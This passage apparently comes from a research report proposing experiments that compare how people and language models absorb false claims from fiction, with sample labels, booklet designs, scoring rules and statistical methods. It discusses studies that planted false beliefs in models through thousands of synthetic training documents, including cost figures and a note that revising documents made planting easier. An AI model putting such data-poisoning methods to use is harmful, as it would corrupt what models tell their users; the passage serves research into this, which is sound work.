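To find out why, they trained nearly 700 models on facts in different formats, with about the same amount of text for each fact. Question-and-answer pairs were generally the most effective format, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the least effective. Models trained on question-and-answer pairs were even better at filling in gaps in articles. When asked directly, models had more trouble recalling facts that had appeared only as a step in a longer piece of reasoning, perhaps the format closest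 to a remark in a story. It made little difference whether the facts concerned real or fictional people, places and things.

Slocum and colleagues found that training on documents taught models claims about as well as training on conversations did, which seems to conflict with this. But they taught one claim at a time, and every document supported it. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even with proportionally more training text. Prose can evidently teach a model a false claim when thousands of documents focus on it. This doesn't show that training on ordinary novels would teach a model an error they mention in passing.

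A model trained on a novel may not repeat its errors simply because it learned nothing from the novel. Checking whether a model learns the true facts from an accurate version of the story can distinguish this from good judgment. In the first narrator experiment, students learned true and false facts at about the same rate. A model that learned only the true facts would be more selective than the students were, while a model that learned neither would simply have failed to learn from the story.

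The lure's role may have the opposite effect on people. A reader has little reason to check a passing remark, whereas a story all about the largest ocean might prompt her to think of the Pacific. However, supporting detail may make an error more persuasive, as it seemed to in Rapp and colleagues' kidnapping story. That story is more like synthetic documents than the ocean story is.

The kind of fact matters too, since Zhao and colleagues found numbers harder to teach than facts about categories. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, models sometimes left out the figure of 183 but still said that police had arrested people for arson. A model might likewise leave out 450°F but still recommend an unusually hot oven. A test for only the exact number would miss this, so comparisons between people and models should use the same kind of lure for both.

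### What seemed plausible beforehand

The probability that the original model gave a false claim predicted well how successfully Slocum and colleagues could plant it, but it probably predicts net leakage less well. They used it to predict the final score, not the increase, and some claims scored highly before any training. Subtracting each claim's score before training would give a better test.

Psychologists more often sort facts by whether readers know the right answer, which differs from how plausible the false answer is. A reader who doesn't know which planet is the biggest may still find Saturn plausible and Pluto absurd. Researchers could instead give people and models the same two-option test beforehand, then compare claims for which both chose the false option about equally often. So far, both people and models seem to pick up plausible errors more easily than implausible ones.

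Sun and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern. The lower the probability a model gave a text's key word before training, the more that word later spread to unrelated answers. It spread little if its original probability was above about one in a thousand. But they measured this spread, not whether the model repeated the text's claim. A surprising word may require a larger change to the weights, which then affects more of the model's other answers. When they rewrote the texts to lead up to the surprising word gradually, its spread fell by a median of 50% to 75%, depending on the model, and the models still learned the original text. An implausible lure might therefore have little effect on the answer to the direct question but still cause errors elsewhere.

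### The label and the delay

A novel's label appears once, on the cover, and applies to everything inside, including accurate facts about real places. To match Slocum and colleagues' warnings, a person would have to see one before each of thousands of texts. This should help the model, since a warning accompanies every repetition of the claim. But the short warning had the same wording each time, so the model could soon predict it perfectly and may have had little more to learn from it. Varying the wording would test this.

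It is harder to match the delay before the test. A reader's memory changes over the following days, and in some studies a story's false claims become more persuasive. A model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, so testing it a year later would give the same result. The nearest equivalent to a delay is further training on other texts. Chang and colleagues measured how much of a fact survives this:

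Share retained = (log-probability now − log-probability before exposure) ÷ (peak log-probability − log-probability before exposure)

The share a model retained fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. It forgot faster after seeing the same passage repeatedly than after seeing paraphrases of it.

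O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty invented facts in sequence, then tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 46% of questions correctly when it had learned every fact from varied examples, but 1% when it had learned them from repeated statements. The difference came from the format of the later facts. In a separate experiment, the model retained 44% to 48% when the next ten facts came with varied examples, and 8% to 9% when they came as repeated statements. How it had learned the original fact had no clear effect.

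The model still retained traces of some facts it had forgotten. Where it failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained, and most of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact. People can also fail to recall something that is still in memory, but the training damaged the model more generally. Even with varied training examples, its average score on unrelated tests fell from 81% to 62%. None of these facts came with a warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would forget the warning before the claim.

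### Which differences can a design remove?

| Difference | People reading a story | Models | Can a design remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the text during the test | None | Full when it is in the prompt, none after training | Yes, by using training |
| Number of exposures | Usually one | One in the prompt, up to tens of thousands in training | Partly, since a model may learn nothing from a human dose |
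| Effect of each exposure | Depends on the reader | Depends on settings the researcher chooses | No, but researchers can report several settings |
| Role of the lure | Often a passing remark | Usually the main subject | Yes |
| Surrounding claims | True and false facts together | All support one false claim | Yes |
| Ability to learn from prose | Good after one reading | Often poor, even after many passes | Partly, by measuring how many true facts the model learns |
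| Type of lure | Often a name | Often a number or a detailed account | Yes |
| Measure of prior belief | Usually knowledge of the right answer | Probability of the false answer | Yes, with the same two-option test |
| Frame | One fiction label for the whole story | A warning on every document | Yes |
| Delay | Minutes to weeks | None, or further training | No, because further training is a different process from the passage of time |

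## How would a matched experiment be built?

A laboratory could give people and models the same short passages under the same labels, then ask both the same questions. The protocol proposed below combines published methods. The numbers of facts, readers and training runs are suggestions, and a pilot would probably change some of them.

### Real facts and invented facts

A matched experiment could start with the stories that Marsh published in 2004 in *Story stimuli for creating false beliefs about the world*, which include "The Doctor Game" and "Ocean Voyage". Using them would make new results easy to compare with old ones.

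Models may know these facts too well. Many come from general knowledge questions that Nelson and Narens published in 1980. Students who read the neutral version in the first narrator experiment answered about 31% correctly, whereas a large model would probably answer nearly all of them correctly. If the model then avoided the lure, we couldn't tell whether it had discounted the story or had seen the correct answer too often to be misled. Examples of the stories and their planted errors also appear in papers and theses, so a model may have trained on them and learned that the stories contain errors.

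Harder questions would only partly help, because most people have never heard of the facts that a large model is unsure about. Neither people nor models would already know invented facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues presented a way to produce such facts in *FictionalQA*, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write 100 short premises for events that could have happened on Earth but didn't, and told it to avoid science fiction. One event involves a "Ring of Silence Protocol", first tested at Lake Ypsilon. The model expanded each premise into a sheet of names, places and dates, then turned each sheet into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.

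The laboratory should generate new events with the same pipeline, since a recent model may have trained on the published ones. It could use 60 real facts and 60 invented ones, with each invented fact taken from a different event. If it generates 100 events, it can hold back the other 40 and ask about them only at the end.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' results show why these unused events are useful. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two-thirds of the events and gave it multiple-choice questions about all of them. Its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on the events in the training documents and from 30.5% to 43.4% on the unused events. The two gains differ by only about half a percentage point, so most of the improvement must have come from something the events had in common, such as the kinds of names and answers that GPT-4o tends to make up. Without the unused events, it would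 have looked as if the model had learned the facts.

An invented fact has no accurate version. A person or a model asked where engineers first tested the fictional Ring of Silence Protocol should leave the question blank or answer that no such protocol exists.

### Pre-testing the facts

Before the experiment, the researchers would put each question to every model and to a separate sample of people, once as an open question and once as a choice between two answers. One answer would be the lure. The other would be the truth if the fact is real, or a second made-up answer of the same kind if the fact is invented.

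Published norms can't replace the human pre-test. Tauber, Dunlosky and colleagues (2013), in *General knowledge norms*, updated the 1980 list because what people know had changed so much. In 1980, most people could name Tonto as the Lone Ranger's sidekick, but by 2012 few could. Coane and Umanath (2021), in *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, also note that older adults typically do better than younger ones on such questions. The pre-test sample should therefore come from the same population as the readers.

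The laboratory could pre-test the readers themselves two weeks beforehand, as in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, to find out what each reader knew. This may not affect the result much, since *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* reports that studying the right answers shortly beforehand protected readers from a story's errors, but merely recalling them did not. Still, an early quiz could alert readers to the topics that matter, so a separate sample is safer for choosing the facts. The laboratory could also pre-test a small group of readers, without telling them the answers.

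Some facts will have to be dropped because too few people recognize them as true. Rapp and colleagues asked 28 students to choose between true and false versions of 16 claims. They replaced the three claims for which fewer than 65% chose the true version, including one for which only 21% did, then tested the new set on 30 other students. At the same failure rate, a laboratory would need to start with about 75 real facts to end up with 60. It should also test more people, because a result of 65% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way with 30 people and about 9 with 100.

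The laboratory can check its invented facts with the method used in *FictionalQA*. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question once without the document and once with it, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They then removed duplicates and every question it had answered correctly without the document, which left 3,036 of the original 7,500.

Even so, many wrong options in the multiple-choice version were easy to rule out, which probably explains why the larger models beat chance before any training. One question asked who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and Thomas Bright was the only person among the four options. The others were "tie", "Western and Eastern" and a phrase about acoustic engineering. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions. A lure and its alternative should therefore be of the same type, such as two lakes or two surnames.

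A reasonable rule would be to keep a fact only if people and each of the models give the lure in at most 10% of open answers before reading anything. For an invented fact, nearly everyone should also be able to find the answer with the passage in front of them. If they can't, the question is unclear and a low rate of leakage would be uninformative.

### Writing the passages and labels

For each fact, the researchers write a passage of about 300 words in the first person, so that it could be either a memoir or a short story. One sentence mentions the fact in passing, and the accurate, misleading and neutral versions differ only in whether that sentence names the Pacific, the Atlantic or no ocean. Every version also includes the same two true facts, since most fiction mixes truth with error.

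Short passages work better here than one long story because a label calling a long story false would also cover the true facts in it. Houts split Marsh's stories into shorter ones to get more observations from each reader, and the result shows that the materials still work in shorter form.

The passages should all have a similar emotional tone. In experiments by Musolff (2026), false stories left a substantial effect on people's beliefs, but the effect disappeared when more neutral stories replaced the ones that implied something good or bad. If some passages were more emotional than others, the effects of tone could be mistaken for differences between facts.

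A label stands above every passage. The five below all have 15 words, so none of them adds more text than another.

| Label | Wording |
|---|---|
| Presented as fact | "The passage below comes from a work of non-fiction and describes real people and events." |
| Fiction | "The passage below comes from a work of fiction and describes invented people and events." |
| Hypothetical | "Suppose that everything in the passage below were so, and think about what would follow." |
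| False | "Anything stated in the passage below about the world's largest ocean is simply not true." |
| Irrelevant | "The passage below has wide margins and takes up about one page of ordinary paper." |

The false label names the topic, so it is more specific than the general warnings in *Learning errors from fiction*. It omits the lure because printing "the Atlantic" again would add another exposure.

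The irrelevant label is the control, because extra text can change a model's answers whatever it contains, and people may read more carefully when there is any notice above a passage. The frame discount compares the fiction label with this control rather than with the factual label, because presenting a passage as fact is itself a frame. *Amazing but true* suggests that readers rely more on factual stories when they update their ideas about reality. If the factual label increased leakage by ten points and the fiction label had no effect, comparing the two would make the fiction label appear to reduce leakage.

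Crossing three versions with four informative labels creates one combination in which an accurate passage is wrongly labeled false. This is still worth testing, because people or models that follow the label should become less willing to name the Pacific. But a reader who sees both accurate and misleading passages labeled false may notice that the label is sometimes wrong and stop trusting it, and a model could learn the same thing in training. So no reader or training run should get both.

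### Putting the booklets together

Each reader gets a booklet of 24 passages, 12 about real facts and 12 about invented ones, all with the same label. The booklet is about 7,200 words long, roughly the length of the kidnapping story that Rapp and colleagues used. Six real facts and six invented ones appear in neutral versions. The other six invented facts appear with their lures. The other six real facts are all misleading in one kind of booklet and all accurate in the other.

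The 60 real facts fill five booklets. Swapping which six facts in each booklet are neutral gives another five, so ten misleading booklets and ten accurate ones cover every fact in every version. The laboratory prints all 20 with each of the five labels, and the same rotation applies to models. A script should assemble the booklets and count the versions to prevent mistakes like one in an experiment by Rapp and colleagues, who had to drop a claim from the analysis because it appeared only in its accurate form.

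Each label needs 160 readers, or 16 for each misleading booklet. This assumes that the fiction label cuts net leakage on the real facts from 32 points to 24, about as large a cut as the forgetful narrator produced. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the laboratory needs the equivalent of about 640 independent answers for each label. Each reader answers six questions on misleading real facts, but these answers aren't independent, because a gullible reader will tend to get several of them wrong. If answers from the same reader have a correlation of 0.1, six of them carry about as much information as four independent ones, so 160 readers provide the equivalent of 640.

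The accurate booklets can have fewer readers, because the experiment only needs to detect a large gain in correct answers from them. With 40 readers for each label, the experiment has 1,000 readers in total. At the end, the researchers ask all of them what the label was. The researchers should then tell every reader which statements were false, and correct any false labels they put above true statements. The main analysis should include readers who forgot the label, since there is no equivalent way to exclude an inattentive model.

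### Giving the same texts to models

For in-context reading, the model gets a whole booklet in its prompt, followed by unrelated text and a question. Each question goes in a new conversation.

To stand in for each reader, the researchers train a fresh copy of the model on the facts in a single booklet. People read only one passage for each fact, which may teach a model almost nothing, so the researchers repeat the training with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents per fact. The first document is the passage that people read. The rest have other narrators and plots but mention the same fact in the same incidental way, under the same kind of label.

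A language model can write these documents with a blank for the name, and a script can then fill in the Pacific, the Atlantic or nothing. At the 2025 prices Slocum and colleagues report, 10,000 documents for each of the 120 facts would cost about $2,400 with the model they mostly used, or $480 with a cheaper one. They also found that revising each document once with the model made the false claims easier to plant, but a second revision did not help.

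The documents should be varied, and none should appear twice. In *FictionalQA*, models trained on the bare fact sheets soon learned them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions, although a person would find the sheets the clearest statement of the facts. Ordinary web pages should make up half of the training text, as in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

Twenty booklets, five labels and five doses make 500 training runs for each model. That is fewer than the nearly 700 models that Zhao and colleagues trained, and the runs with small doses are short. For a very large model, the laboratory could use only two or three of the doses. The laboratory should keep the learning rate the same throughout, then repeat one dose at a second rate to see how much the results depend on it.

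The accurate booklets show whether a model can learn facts from passing remarks. If it doesn't learn the true facts even from 10,000 documents, the laboratory would need a second set of texts in which the fact is the main subject, and people would have to read those too.

### The quiz and the scoring

People do puzzles for about five minutes between the booklet and the quiz. The trained model instead gets a fixed number of further training steps, say 100, on unrelated text. At every dose, the last document about each fact should come the same number of steps before the test, or the model will have had longer to forget some facts than others.

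The quiz can follow the first narrator experiment, with 24 questions on the facts in the booklet and 28 on other subjects. The unrelated questions also show whether training has damaged a model's general knowledge. People and models get the same instructions: answer according to what is true in the real world, keep the answer to a few words, and leave the question blank rather than guess. A model needs some way to leave a blank, such as writing "blank".

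Each question has five wordings. A reader sees one, chosen at random, and a model answers all five. Raters then put every answer into one of four classes.

| Class | Real fact | Invented fact |
|---|---|---|
| Lure | "The Atlantic" | "Lake Ypsilon" |
| Correct | "The Pacific" | "There is no such protocol" |
| Other | "The Indian Ocean" | "Lake Geneva" |
| Blank | No answer | No answer |

An answer that mentions the lure isn't always leakage. "The story had the Atlantic, but it's the Pacific" is correct, and "the Atlantic, according to the story" belongs under "other" because it makes no claim about the real world. Raters should see the answers in one mixed list, without knowing the label or whether a person or a model wrote them. Researchers can correct spelling and remove formatting first to make this possible.

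The results should give each rate both as a share of all answers, including blanks, and as a share of only the lures and correct answers, because the choice of denominator can change which group seems to leak more. For the invented facts, a blank is a good response, so only the share of all answers makes sense.

### Why 1,200 answers may be worth only 47

Asking a model many questions about each of a few planted claims adds little information, even though the answers are quick and cheap to collect. A laboratory that plants 24 claims, the number that Slocum and colleagues used, and asks 50 questions about each gets 1,200 answers. But a model that gives 450°F as the baking temperature in one answer will probably give it in most of the other 49.

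The intraclass correlation measures how alike the answers about the same fact are. At zero, they are no more alike than answers about different facts, and at one, a single answer is enough to predict all the others. The number of independent answers that would give the same precision is:

Equivalent independent answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (questions per fact − 1) × intraclass correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 answers give about as much information as 1,200 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 47, independent answers. If the model gave the lure half the time, the margin of error would be about 14 points, compared with about 3 if all 1,200 answers were treated as independent.

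| Facts | Questions per fact | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 40 |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 47 |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 200 |
| 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 218 |

With 24 facts, going from five questions per fact to 50 adds the equivalent of only seven independent answers, and no number of questions could take the total above 48. Going from 24 facts to 120 multiplies the total by five. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, which the laboratory should replace with an estimate from its pilot, but adding facts is better than adding questions unless the correlation is very small.

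### Analyzing the answers

The main analysis is a mixed logistic regression, which both the narrator experiments and Rapp and colleagues used. It predicts whether an answer is the lure:

Log-odds of the lure = baseline + misleading version + label + (misleading version × label) + fact + reader or training run

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the answer is the lure divided by the chance that it isn't. The term that multiplies the version by the label matters most because it shows whether a label changes the effect of reading the lure. The last two terms are random effects, which account for differences in how tempting the lures are and how easily readers are misled. They help keep one very tempting lure from looking like the effect of a label. The regression should also let the effect of the misleading version vary between facts.

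The laboratory would fit the regression separately for people and for each model at each dose, and for real and invented facts. It would then have to convert the predictions back into percentages before calculating net leakage. A rise from 5% to 37% is the same step in log-odds as a rise from 60% to 94%, so equal coefficients for people and models needn't mean equal leakage in percentage points.

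### A worked example

The counts below are invented. They show the answers on real facts from the 160 readers who had misleading booklets under each of three labels. Each reader answers six questions on misleading facts and six on neutral ones, so every row has 960 answers.

| Label | Version | Lure | Correct | Other | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Misleading | 336 | 202 | 96 | 326 |
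| Irrelevant | Neutral | 48 | 288 | 144 | 480 |
| Fiction | Misleading | 288 | 221 | 96 | 355 |
| Fiction | Neutral | 48 | 288 | 134 | 490 |
| False | Misleading | 144 | 240 | 144 | 432 |
| False | Neutral | 72 | 264 | 144 | 480 |

Under the irrelevant label, readers gave the lure in 336 of 960 answers (35%) after the misleading version and in 48 of 960 (5%) after the neutral one, so net leakage is 30 points. Under the fiction label, the rates are 30% and 5%, so net leakage is 25 points and the frame discount is 1 − 25/30, or 17%. Under the false label, the rates are 15% and 7.5%, so net leakage is 7.5 points and the discount is 1 − 7.5/30, or 75%.

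| Label | Net leakage, all answers | Frame discount | Net leakage, lures and correct answers only | Frame discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 30.0 points | – | 48.2 points | – |
| Fiction | 25.0 points | 17% | 42.3 points | 12% |
| False | 7.5 points | 75% | 16.1 points | 67% |

Each label needs its own neutral condition. In this example, readers of a neutral passage gave the lure slightly more often with the false label than with the irrelevant one, perhaps because being told to distrust the passage made some of them doubt that the answer was the Pacific. If the researchers had subtracted the 5% baseline measured with the irrelevant label, they would have put net leakage at 10 points and the discount at 67%.

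Now suppose a model trains on 1,000 documents for each fact. There are 300 answers per label, from ten runs with the misleading booklets, six misleading facts in each and five wordings of each question. The model gives the lure in 240 answers under the irrelevant label and 225 under the false label. After neutral documents, it gives the lure in 15 of 300 answers under each label. Net leakage is therefore 75 percentage points with the irrelevant label and 70 with the false one, a discount of about 7%.

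The 300 answers cover only 60 facts, so with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 they give about as much information as 100 independent answers. The researchers can estimate the discount's margin of error by resampling the facts and runs with replacement a few thousand times and recalculating the discount each time. The range in this example is about −10% to 25% by a rough calculation, though comparing the labels fact by fact might narrow it. The model clearly leaks more than the readers and benefits less from the false label, but these runs alone aren't enough to tell whether the label helped it at all.

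## What rate of leakage would count as unusual?

Whether a rate of leakage is unusual depends on what we compare it with. We could use the rate for people who read the same texts, the rate for the same model without the frame, or the answers of an ideal reader, who gives every source exactly the weight it deserves. For example, net leakage of 35 points in a model that has read one realistic story would be roughly the same as in students, but it would clearly be a mistake if the text had carried a trustworthy label saying it was false.

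| Yardstick | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People given the same texts | Does the model leak more than people do? | Whether the people were right to believe the claim |
| The same model without the frame | Does the frame reduce leakage? | Whether the remaining leakage is high |
| An ideal reader | Is it reasonable to believe the claim? | How common the mistake is |

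A rate could also be unusual compared with the rates of other models. But Slocum and colleagues got scores near the maximum from models of very different sizes, so almost complete acceptance seems normal after training on their unlabeled documents. A developer who compared a new model only with older ones could conclude that nothing was wrong.

### Raw rates and frame discounts can disagree

Two invented models both give the lure 2% of the time after neutral texts. Model A gives it 90% of the time after misleading texts with no label and 85% of the time when the same texts are labeled as fiction. Its net leakage falls from 88 points to 83, so the frame discount is 1 − 83/88, or about 6%. Model B gives the lure 10% of the time without the label and 6% with it. Its net leakage falls from 8 points to 4, a discount of 50%.

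| Model | Lure rate without the label | Lure rate with the label | Net leakage with the label | Frame discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 83 points | 6% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 4 points | 50% |
| C | 90% | 30% | 28 points | 68% |

The label removed half of B's leakage and hardly any of A's, even though A's rate fell by 5 points and B's by only 4.

The two measures can also rank models differently. The label helps model C more than it helps B, but C still leaks seven times as much as B. A developer choosing a model to release would prefer B, because its users would get fewer false answers. A researcher studying whether models can use a fiction label would learn more from C, since B may have leaked so little only because it learned almost nothing from the texts.

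B's discount is also much less certain than A's. If each rate came from 300 independent answers, the 95% interval would be about 0% to 12% for A's discount and about 5% to 95% for B's.

### How much a frame helps people

The closest figures for a human frame discount are the 23% and 27% from the first two narrator experiments. The 23% uses one neutral rate for both kinds of narrator. The actual neutral rates were 4.2% for reliable narrators and 4.9% for unreliable ones, and subtracting each narrator's own rate gives a discount of 25%.

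The small number of students matters more than the choice of baseline. In the first experiment, the regression estimate of the difference between the narrators was 0.386 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.179. By a rough conversion, the true discount could be anywhere from about 2% to 44% in the first experiment, and from about 7% to 51% in the second. A model with a discount of 10% would therefore not be clearly worse than people, even though 10% is less than half of either human figure.

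Narrator reliability is different from a fiction label. The stories varied in how much the narrator knew or remembered, but readers knew that all of them were fiction. Reliability was also a fairly mild cue. When students in the first experiment rated how believable the facts were from 1 to 7, the average was 5.18 for reliable narrators and 4.40 for unreliable ones, which is still above the middle of the scale.

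A fiction label may help people less than this, or not at all. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024), a review by philosophers and psychologists, describes a 2000 study by Green and Brock in which the label made very little difference, as in Strange and Leung's study. It also cites a 1999 study by Prentice and Gerrig in which readers who thought a story was fiction were more likely to accept false claims from it, such as that mental illness is contagious, than readers who thought it was non-fiction. This would be a negative frame discount, possibly because people read fiction less critically. Currie and colleagues consider it an open question whether knowing that a work is fiction ever weakens its effect on belief.

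These studies measured how far readers agreed with statements, so they don't show how much a label reduces leakage into quiz answers. Still, they suggest that if a fiction label didn't reduce a model's leakage, the model would be much like a person. We can't assume the same for a label saying that a text is false, because people seem to respond when told that a specific claim is untrue, as the debriefed readers of fake news did.

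### What an ideal reader would believe

To tell whether people or a model are making a mistake, we need to know how much a reader ought to learn from a story, which comparing them with each other can't show. Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. It updates the probability of a claim according to how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

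Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. This is her prior. She then reads a story in which a character says so. Suppose also that a story like this would say so 80% of the time if the Atlantic really were the largest ocean, and 5% of the time if it weren't. All three numbers are invented. Her new probability is:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8

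An ideal reader would be 80% sure of a false claim after one remark by a made-up character. Her reasoning is sound, because the remark is 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, but in this story the claim happened to be false.

On a quiz that discourages guessing, an ideal reader might answer only when she is more than 50% sure. If she were 80% sure of the lure, she would then name the Atlantic every time, not 80% of the time. With evidence this strong, any prior above 1 in 17, or about 6%, would take her past 50%. Readers whose prior was already above 50% would have named the Atlantic without the story, so net leakage in a group of ideal readers would equal the share whose priors were between 6% and 50%. If about a third of students were in that range, the 32 points in the first narrator experiment would match the ideal.

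Nobody measured those students' priors, though a pre-test could do so by asking people how likely each answer is.

The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. All the numbers are again illustrative.

| Case | Prior | Chance of the remark if the claim is true | Chance of the remark if it is false | Probability after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
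| A forgetful narrator | 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| A general warning that stories contain errors | 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| A novelist's guess about a historical figure's motives | 20% | 50% | 40% | 24% |
| A laboratory story with equal numbers of true and false facts | 20% | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| A reader who is 99% sure of the right answer | 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |

The forgetful narrator's row may explain why students in the narrator experiments repeated fewer of an unreliable narrator's errors but learned just as many of her true facts. This result is odd because someone who distrusts a narrator ought to doubt everything she says. Suppose a reader's prior is 10% for the lure and 50% for the truth. Hearing the lure raises the reader's belief in it to 64% with the reliable narrator but only 40% with the forgetful one, so the reader would give it as an answer only with the reliable narrator.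 Hearing the truth raises belief in it to 94% and 86% respectively, so the reader answers correctly either way. Distrust would then reduce only the false answers, as it did in the experiments.

The last row fits people much less well. An ideal reader who was sure the answer was the Pacific would almost never switch to the Atlantic because of a story. But *Creating illusions of knowledge* found that the stories' errors affected answers about facts readers had known with high confidence as much as answers about facts they hadn't known. At least for facts people know confidently, the human rate is higher than it should be, and a model that matched it would be making the same mistake.

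### How much trust does a story deserve?

The original example assumes that stories are a good source of facts. Currie and colleagues defend this for some facts and not others, using Hilary Mantel's novels about the Tudor court. Someone who learns from *Bring Up the Bodies* that Anne Boleyn was executed for treason has formed that belief reasonably, because historical novels normally keep to the known major events. A reader who decides that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel makes her has less justification, since the historical record is unclear and novelists claim the right to speculate about motives. In the table, such a guess raises the probability only from 20% to 24%. The same novel under the same label can therefore justify believing one claim and not another.

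Readers can learn history from Mantel even if she isn't trying to teach it. Currie and colleagues point out that we can learn it is raining by watching someone pick up an umbrella, though she isn't telling us anything. A novelist who sends a character across the largest ocean may likewise reveal what she believes without meaning to inform anyone.

But readers often can't tell which details an author has checked. The 1964 film *Fail Safe* seemed to show how American bombers could attack the Soviet Union by accident, but its plot is widely accepted to depend on misrepresenting the real controls. Friend (2014) points out in *Believing in Stories* that fiction mixes truths with falsehoods and that publishers and others rarely vet it for accuracy. Readers should therefore be careful, but the psychological evidence suggests that they are not. If stories included a given false claim 20% of the time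 instead of 5%, an ideal reader of the ocean story would end up only 50% sure of the claim.

A general warning should have a similar effect. In *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti discuss readers who form beliefs about the real world from stories presented as fiction, even after a warning that the stories may contain falsehoods. They argue that such beliefs are a problem for the theory that belief by its nature aims at truth. The Bayesian calculation partly justifies these readers. A warning that some facts are wrong doesn't identify them, and if most facts in the story are still true, a reader who rejected them all would lose more than she gained. But the warning should still make some difference, and in *Learning errors from fiction* it made none.

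The laboratory stories deserve very little trust. In the first narrator experiment, each story had as many misleading facts as accurate ones. If the experimenters always used the Atlantic as the wrong answer, the story would be equally likely to call it the largest ocean whether or not it was, and an ideal reader who knew this would learn nothing from the claim. Students couldn't know it, and they presumably read the stories like any others. A model trained on papers about these experiments might know it, so the ideal answer to the same text could differ between people and models.

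An ideal reader also remembers where she came across a claim. Gander and colleagues note that a book's title or a theater's stage can show people that something is fiction while they are reading or watching, but these cues are usually missing when they try to remember it later. A person may therefore judge a story sensibly at the time and later repeat its errors as fact because she has forgotten the source. This would count as a mistake when compared with the ideal reader, but the comparison wouldn't show whether memory or judgment was at fault.

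### When the claim carries a false label

Now suppose the story has a label marking its claim about the largest ocean as false. After the story alone, the ideal reader thought there was an 80% chance that the Atlantic was the largest. If such labels are right 99% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, the label lowers that probability to about 4%. With more reliable labels, it approaches zero. She would no longer give the lure as her answer, and any net leakage would be hard to justify.

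If the labels are right only 80% of the time, she ends up 50% confident in the claim. If they are right 16 times in 17, or about 94% of the time, the label exactly cancels the effect of the story and she returns to her prior of 20%. So she should end up believing the claim more than she did at first only when the label is weaker evidence than the story.

Psychologists have reached a similar conclusion about the continued influence effect, which is people's reliance on information after it has been retracted. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) treated the original report and the retraction as contradictory testimony from two sources, and showed that keeping some belief in the report can be rational. Most other explanations treat the effect as a bias. As a group, the study's 101 participants shared the assumptions that make the effect rational,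 and they trusted the sources less once the sources contradicted each other. But very few individuals could carry out the full calculation.

According to Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, the effect is rational if the source of the retraction is less credible than the original source, and irrational otherwise. This is the condition from the ocean example, with credibility in place of the strength of the evidence.

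The argument is a weak defense of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents with warnings. A retraction and the report it corrects usually come from different sources, and one may deserve more trust. Here the warning and the false claim were in the same document, so there was no rival source to prefer. The short warning leaves some room for doubt because it mentions "something false" without identifying it. The long warning identifies the false parts, but it worked no better on plausible claims.

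Repetition doesn't justify leakage from labeled documents either. Without a label, a few independent sources can justify believing a very unlikely claim. If the prior is 1 in 1,000 and each source is as informative as the ocean story, three of them raise the probability to 80%. But thousands of documents from a single author provide little more evidence than one, and a trusted label marking each as false should cancel whatever evidence remains. An ideal reader's leakage would therefore stay near zero however many of these documents it read. If a model's leakage rises with the number of labeled documents, the model is responding to repetition in a way an ideal reader would not.

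It makes sense to ask how far language models fall short of this standard, because they already weigh sources to a small extent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that training can lead a model to take in more from a source with a good track record. They suggest that models might learn to use other information about their training documents in the same way.

### A rule for reaching a verdict

The rule proposed here applies to experiments that give people and models the same texts. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest difference in net leakage between people and a model that they would call unusual. A margin of 15 points seems reasonable, because changing the narrator from forgetful to expert moved human net leakage by 14 points. With a smaller margin, the researchers could call a model unusual over a difference that changing the narrator can produce in people.

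They then estimate the model's net leakage minus the human figure and its 95% interval, and look at where the whole interval falls.

| 95% interval for the difference (model minus people) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above +15 points | Unusually high |
| Entirely between −15 and +15 points | Similar to people |
| Entirely below −15 points | Unusually low |
| Anything else | Undecided |

Suppose a model has a net leakage of 50 points and people have 32. The difference of 18 points is larger than the margin, but if the interval runs from 8 to 28 points, the verdict is "undecided", and the researchers need more facts or more training runs. The rule also prevents researchers from concluding that models and people are alike just because a small experiment found no significant difference. The verdict is "similar to people" only if the experiment is precise enough to rule out a large difference.

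The researchers should judge each combination of frame and dose separately. A model might leak 0 points after 10 documents and 70 after 10,000. The average of 35 would look human, although the model isn't like people at either dose. Five frames and five doses make 25 comparisons, and a few could be wrong by chance, so the researchers should name the most important comparison in advance.

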